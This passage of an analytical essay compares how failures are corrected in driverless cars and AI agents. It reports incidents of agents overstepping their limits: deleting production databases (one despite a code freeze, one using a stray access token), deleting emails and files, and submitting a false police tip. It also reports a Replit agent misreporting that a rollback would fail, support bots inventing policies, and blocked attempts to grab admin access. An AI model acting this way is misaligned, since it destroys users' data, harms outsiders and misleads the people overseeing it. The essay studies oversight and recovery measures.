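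The different results fit the distinction between boundaries that a car can check exactly and conditions that somebody has to interpret. Waymo can take a freeway off the map, and no car will enter it. To keep cars out of floods, it has to either predict accurately where the water will be or suspend service across whole cities whenever heavy rain is likely. Suspending service works, but people then have to find another way home in the storm.

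A geofence barely helps with school buses, because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city. The operator could instead suspend service at certain hours. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo kept operating, evidently because it trusted the update it had just finished. Given the incidents in January, suspending service during those hours seems to have been the better choice, at least until Waymo could show that the update had worked.

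Tesla could shrink its domain as well. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict supervised systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's position was that the driver decides where the system is suitable. Withdrawal would be easier for Tesla than for Waymo in one respect, because if the software won't start in fog, the owner can drive by hand and isn't stranded. But customers have paid for a system that works almost anywhere, and the car must first recognize the fog, which is the ability NHTSA is investigating. Tesla could use weather reports instead of the cameras for this, as an operator does when it suspends service in a city before a storm.

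## Correcting failures in AI agents

A car company can rarely undo the harm from a crash. An AI agent works mainly on files, databases and messages, and people can restore many of these. If an agent deletes a file, the file's owner can recover it from a backup. If it breaks a program, a developer can go back to an earlier version of the code. So companies that use agents have another chance to limit the harm when both the agent and its supervisor fail.

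Some actions are irreversible as soon as the agent takes them. If an agent emails a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget what they read. A bank may return a mistaken payment, but often only if the recipient cooperates. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't retrieve data that somebody copied before the change.

Noticing a failure can also be harder in software. A taxi stalled across an intersection attracts attention within minutes, while a wrong number in a database looks like any other number. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a Salt Security survey in which only 12.5% of organizations could consistently trace everything an agent had done, and only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. Salt Security sells security software, so it benefits from these low figures, but they suggest that many companies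 know less about their agents than Waymo knows about its cars.

### Databases deleted by coding agents

Replit makes a coding agent that builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was running a 12-day test of the agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held live data.

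Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data anyway, and his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, show that he had done so by July 18. Another user might have believed the agent and given up, so people need a way to check, without relying on the agent, what they can recover.

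Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a review of the causes, according to NDTV. Separating the databases was probably the most important change, because it replaced a written instruction, the code freeze, with a limit on the agent's access.

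In April 2026 another coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, according to ITPro. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. One command removed the database and its backups, and the whole incident took nine seconds. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and recovered its data two days later, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*.

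Replit's repair could not have helped PocketOS, which used an agent and servers from other companies. When Waymo fixes its software, every Waymo car gets the fix, but the same AI model runs in thousands of environments that customers have set up differently, so each customer has to find its own stray access tokens.

Other companies recovered less. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of Sweden's version of *The Challenge*, a television competition. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks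 before release*, the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Both could be at fault, since someone had given the agent access to the files without checking that the backup worked.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be difficult. Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, a general assistant, when it began deleting hundreds of her emails. She tried several times to stop it remotely and then had to intervene in person, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). A typed request to stop can fail like any other written instruction, but revoking the agent's access to the mailbox would not depend on the model obeying.

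### Three actions that automated review blocked

Anthropic describes three cases inside the company in which automated review stopped Claude before it could take a harmful action. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, during a long session, it tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

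Nobody had to undo anything, because Claude then found a safer method or asked the user. Blocking the report mattered most, since Anthropic could not have fully reversed the publication. An administrator could have withdrawn the excessive access, but only after noticing it. The training jobs could probably have restarted from saved copies, with some delay.

These examples show that automated review can stop serious mistakes in ordinary work. But Anthropic chose the examples, and it doesn't report how many harmful actions the reviewer allowed over the same period. A block also stops only one attempt, so the model may try the same thing the next day unless someone changes it or its permissions.

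Automated review could help with that because, unlike a driver who brakes in time, it can leave a record of each action it stops. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Some of those blocks were probably false alarms, but engineers who read the records could find dangerous patterns in the agents' behavior before any harm occurred.

### A false tip to the police

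On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The form falsely indicated that the sender might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic, not a customer, had given the model the task of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out.

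*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model had sent the form. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam label therefore limited the harm before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem.

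Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". This may help in many situations, but it leaves some chance of a repeat. Running this kind of test on saved copies of web pages would be a stronger fix, because a submitted form couldn't reach anyone.

The White House responded to this and other incidents with a reporting mandate for AI companies (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Mandatory reporting could shorten the wait between when a company discovers a failure and when it warns the people affected. That wait can be long. Cross reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026 and that OpenAI didn't notify the government until September 10. But a company can report a failure only after noticing it, and in Philadelphia most of the delay came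 before Anthropic knew.

### Two support bots that gave wrong answers

Customer-support bots have much narrower domains. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, which was on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after the trip.

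Moffatt learned of the error when Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. Air Canada still refused the refund. A year later, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. His loss took 15 months to correct, although the airline had known the cause for a year. The ruling doesn't establish how many other travelers received the same answer.

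Cursor's support bot made a similar mistake in April 2025. A technical fault was logging some programmers out of Cursor when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to the company, the bot replied under the name "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy.

Angry customers posted the reply on Reddit, and some said they were canceling. Ars Technica reported that a Cursor employee corrected the claim there about three hours later. The company apologized, refunded the customer who had complained and began labeling AI replies to support emails. Cursor responded far faster than Air Canada, but in both cases customers noticed the error before the company did.

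| Case | Who noticed, and when | What was undone | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletes a database | The user, by July 18, 2025 | Data restored by rollback | Separate databases, better rollback, planning-only mode |
| Claude attempts three harmful actions | Automated review, before they ran | Nothing to undo | Claude took a safer route or asked the user |
| Claude sends a false tip | Anthropic, after more than two months | Police informed after 81 days | Training to make a repeat less likely |
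| Air Canada's chatbot misstates a policy | The customer, when the airline refused his claim | Compensation after 15 months | The airline promised to update the chatbot |
| Cursor's bot invents a policy | Customers, within hours | Public correction and a refund | Labels on AI replies |

### Whether narrow agents are easier to correct

One argument for narrow agents is that their failures are easier to trace because they can do fewer things. When a support bot gives a wrong answer, an engineer has only a few places to look, such as the policy document, the search that retrieves it and the model's wording. An engineer investigating why a coding agent deleted a database may have to check every tool, file and password the agent could use.

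Permissions can limit what a narrow agent does with its tools, such as capping refunds at $50, but they can't restrict it to true statements. Neither support bot needed a tool to cause trouble, because customers acted on what they read. A company could allow its bot to show only passages from approved documents, but the bot would then answer fewer questions and could still pick the wrong passage.

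Narrow agents are also easier to test. An airline can write several hundred questions with known answers and rerun them after every change, while nobody could write a comparable list for an agent that accepts any programming task. But someone has to think of the questions first, and Cursor's staff had no obvious reason to test for a policy that didn't exist. These tests are therefore better at preventing known errors from coming back than at finding new ones.

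A narrow agent's worst single mistake is also usually smaller. Moffatt's damages before interest and fees were C$650.88, while PocketOS lost its database and backups at once. But a support bot can repeat a small mistake thousands of times with nobody watching.

Suppose that a bot handles 5,000 conversations a week and misstates a policy in 1 of every 200, misleading 25 customers a week (all figures in this example are invented). If 1 in 20 of those customers realizes it and complains, and the company needs three complaints to recognize a pattern, the bot will mislead about 60 people over roughly two and a half weeks before the company notices. Staff who read 100 random conversations a week would find, on average, one error every two weeks. If damages for each error matched Moffatt's, 60 errors would cost about C$39,000 in total, most of it borne by customers who never complained.

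Once the company knows about this kind of mistake, it can still correct it if it has kept its records. It can search the stored conversations for the same question, contact everyone who got the wrong answer, and change the bot once for all customers. A narrow domain therefore helps most with finding the cause and preventing a repeat. It doesn't help much with noticing errors, unless the company regularly checks cases that nobody has complained about.

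### Whether human approval makes broad agents easier to correct

Mistakes should be easier to notice with a broad agent that needs human approval, because the person who would suffer from a mistake is often the one using the agent, as Lemkin was. Users know what they wanted, can refuse an action before it happens, and can explain afterward what the agent was doing.

In Anthropic's controlled study, however, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People are therefore likely to notice many failures only after the harm is done, and that can happen quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at that speed. Approval also doesn't help with damage the user can't see, such as a leaked password that a stranger uses months later.

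An agent's maker may never hear about a failure that a customer notices. Replit's chief executive responded after Lemkin described his experience to a large audience, which most users don't have. In a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers, 31% had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, commissioned the poll. Even if the true share is much lower, it implies far more incidents than have become public.

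Preventing a repeat failure is the weakest step in correcting broad agents. A customer can remove a permission, which reliably prevents one kind of failure, but only in that customer's systems. The maker can retrain the model for everyone, but this only makes a failure less likely. Updating automated review can reduce a known kind of failure much faster than retraining for every customer who uses the review, though the reviewer will still miss some cases.

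### Whether reversibility matters more

The harm formula can include recovery as a third factor:

**lasting harm rate = error rate × miss rate × share of harm that nobody can undo**

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and backups can restore everything in 19 of 20 cases. Both figures are invented, but the miss rates in the table come from Anthropic's controlled study.

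| Protection | Miss rate | Share nobody can undo | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval, no backup | 86% | 1 | about 1 task in 1,200 |
| Automated review, no backup | 11% | 1 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Human approval and backups | 86% | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Automated review and backups | 11% | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 180,000 |

In this example, adding backups reduces lasting harm more than replacing the human approver with automated review. Backups also protect against errors that no supervisor would recognize. The engineer Vanlightly likewise treats remediation, or what happens after an AI system goes wrong, as a separate question, with the Replit deletion and an incident in which Google's Gemini CLI agent lost a user's files as examples.

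The table assumes that backups fail independently of the agent. At PocketOS they didn't, because the same command deleted the data and its backups. A company can avoid this by keeping backups in an account that the agent has no password for, and by regularly testing whether they restore. Recovery also depends on noticing the error in time. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip, and a company that keeps backups for 30 days may have no clean copy left after that long. Customers also can't use a service while its owner is restoring it.

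For messages, payments and leaked secrets, the last factor in the formula is close to 1. A company can sometimes lower it by adding a delay, such as holding an email in the outbox for ten minutes or sending a refund the next morning. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the action during that time, and it slows the service. Only 0.8% of Claude's tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but a delay or a ban would be most useful for those calls.

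Whether an agent's actions can be undone also depends partly on its domain. A company can list every action a refund agent can take and build a way to cancel each one. It can't do this for an agent that can run any command, since one of those commands may delete the backups. Instead, it would have to save copies of the whole environment and restrict what the agent can send out of it.

When an agent works inside a company's own systems, being able to undo its actions probably matters more than whether the agent is narrow or broad. A coding agent with isolated data and tested backups can make many mistakes without lasting harm. When an agent's actions affect outsiders, the limits on what it may do matter more, because those actions often can't be undone.

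### Drexler, Aguirre and Mitchell on limiting agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a broader argument about safety on limiting individual AI systems. He argued that AI could become capable of nearly any task without anyone building a single general agent. Companies could instead develop many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, and use such services to automate the development of new ones. Separate services could check each other's work, and if one failed, its owner could replace it while the others kept running.

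Gwern Branwen's earlier essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gives a reason to doubt that the market would stay with bounded services. Branwen argued that systems are more useful and can learn better when they choose their own actions, so competition would favor such systems. The popularity of general coding agents supports this argument. But most of the business agents that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 followed structured workflows, and automated review is itself a bounded service that checks a general agent, much as Drexler proposed.

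Bounded services can also fail when they work together. In Salt Security's survey, 76.8% of organizations ran agents that could chain actions across other agents, tools and programs. One service can then pass an error to the next, and engineers may struggle to find where it began. Drexler's proposal makes correction easier only if somebody records how the services interact.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, warned more urgently in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of these is easier to control. A driverless taxi, for example, is highly autonomous but can only drive, while a general assistant that acts only on request has little autonomy. A system with all three might be able to prevent people from stopping it, and correction would then fail at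 an early step. Aguirre proposed caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict legal liability for developers who combine the three properties.

One reply is that all three properties come in degrees, so any line between permitted and forbidden systems would be partly arbitrary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who also separate autonomy from generality, want oversight to vary with the level of autonomy. They warn that identical standards for very different agents would create unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps. Aguirre could accept much of this, since he proposes stricter rules for riskier systems, but he would still have to defend a particular limit. Another reply is that a country or company that accepted the limit might fall behind one that didn't, which is why Aguirre wants governments to coordinate.

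The recorded incidents are only weak evidence for Aguirre's warning. The false tip came from Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, and the agent at PocketOS needed only a token that somebody had left in a file. Better permissions would have prevented both failures. The incidents do support a more modest version of the warning, because in each case an agent with a broad range of actions did something nobody had prepared for, and no person stopped it.

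Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. By "fully autonomous" they meant agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, which excludes a driverless taxi with a fixed domain. In their example from 1980, computers wrongly indicated a large Soviet missile attack, and people found the mistake by checking other warning systems.

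That example also shows that human control requires training for the task and independent information, which the people who checked the warning had. A developer who answers a hundred permission prompts a day often has neither. A critic could therefore agree with Mitchell and colleagues that people should keep control and still prefer automated review to manual approval of each step. People would exercise that control by setting permissions, choosing goals and keeping the ability to shut the agent down.

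### What buyers reward

Buyers experience interruptions every day, but most will rarely need to recover from a disaster. Anthropic's main commercial claim for automated review is that customers who adopted it on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic attributes this increase to fewer interruptions.

The figure doesn't establish that automated review caused the increase. These customers chose to use it, and teams that were already productive or had many routine tasks may have been more likely to adopt it. If they had already been shipping 20% more than other teams, automated review would account for an increase of only about 4%. Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the comparison. It could get a better answer by giving automated review to randomly chosen teams first. Even then, more pull requests might mean smaller changes or more work for reviewers.

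A buyer might still sensibly accept some additional failures in exchange for fewer interruptions. Suppose, using invented figures, that prompts take 15 minutes of each developer's day, or about 60 hours a year. Suppose also that each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster in which the company loses 2,000 hours of work. The expected loss is two hours per developer per year. If removing the prompts doubled the risk, the company would lose another two hours but save 60.

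The calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the buyer. The car rental companies that relied on PocketOS when it lost its database had not chosen the agent or its permissions. The Philadelphia police had no part in the test that sent them a false tip. Buyers have little financial reason to pay for correction that protects outsiders unless the law or public pressure makes them responsible.

Courts and regulators have begun to hold companies responsible for their AI agents' actions. Air Canada implied in its defense that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected that argument. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also declined to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. But the tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the C$812 it awarded is too little to affect an airline's budget.

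Some evidence suggests that buyers value correctability. Anthropic initially left automated review off by default for its Enterprise customers so that their administrators could examine the change. Gusto adopted automated review because constant prompts were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so fewer interruptions probably also meant better protection there. Replit improved its recovery tools within days of a public failure.

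Other companies seem to change less after an incident. Cross cites an IBM study in which 80% of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior management in the past year. Only 40% of those organizations had changed their AI policies in response. A buyer who wants to judge more than how smoothly a product runs could ask the seller to delete a test database during the demonstration and time the recovery.
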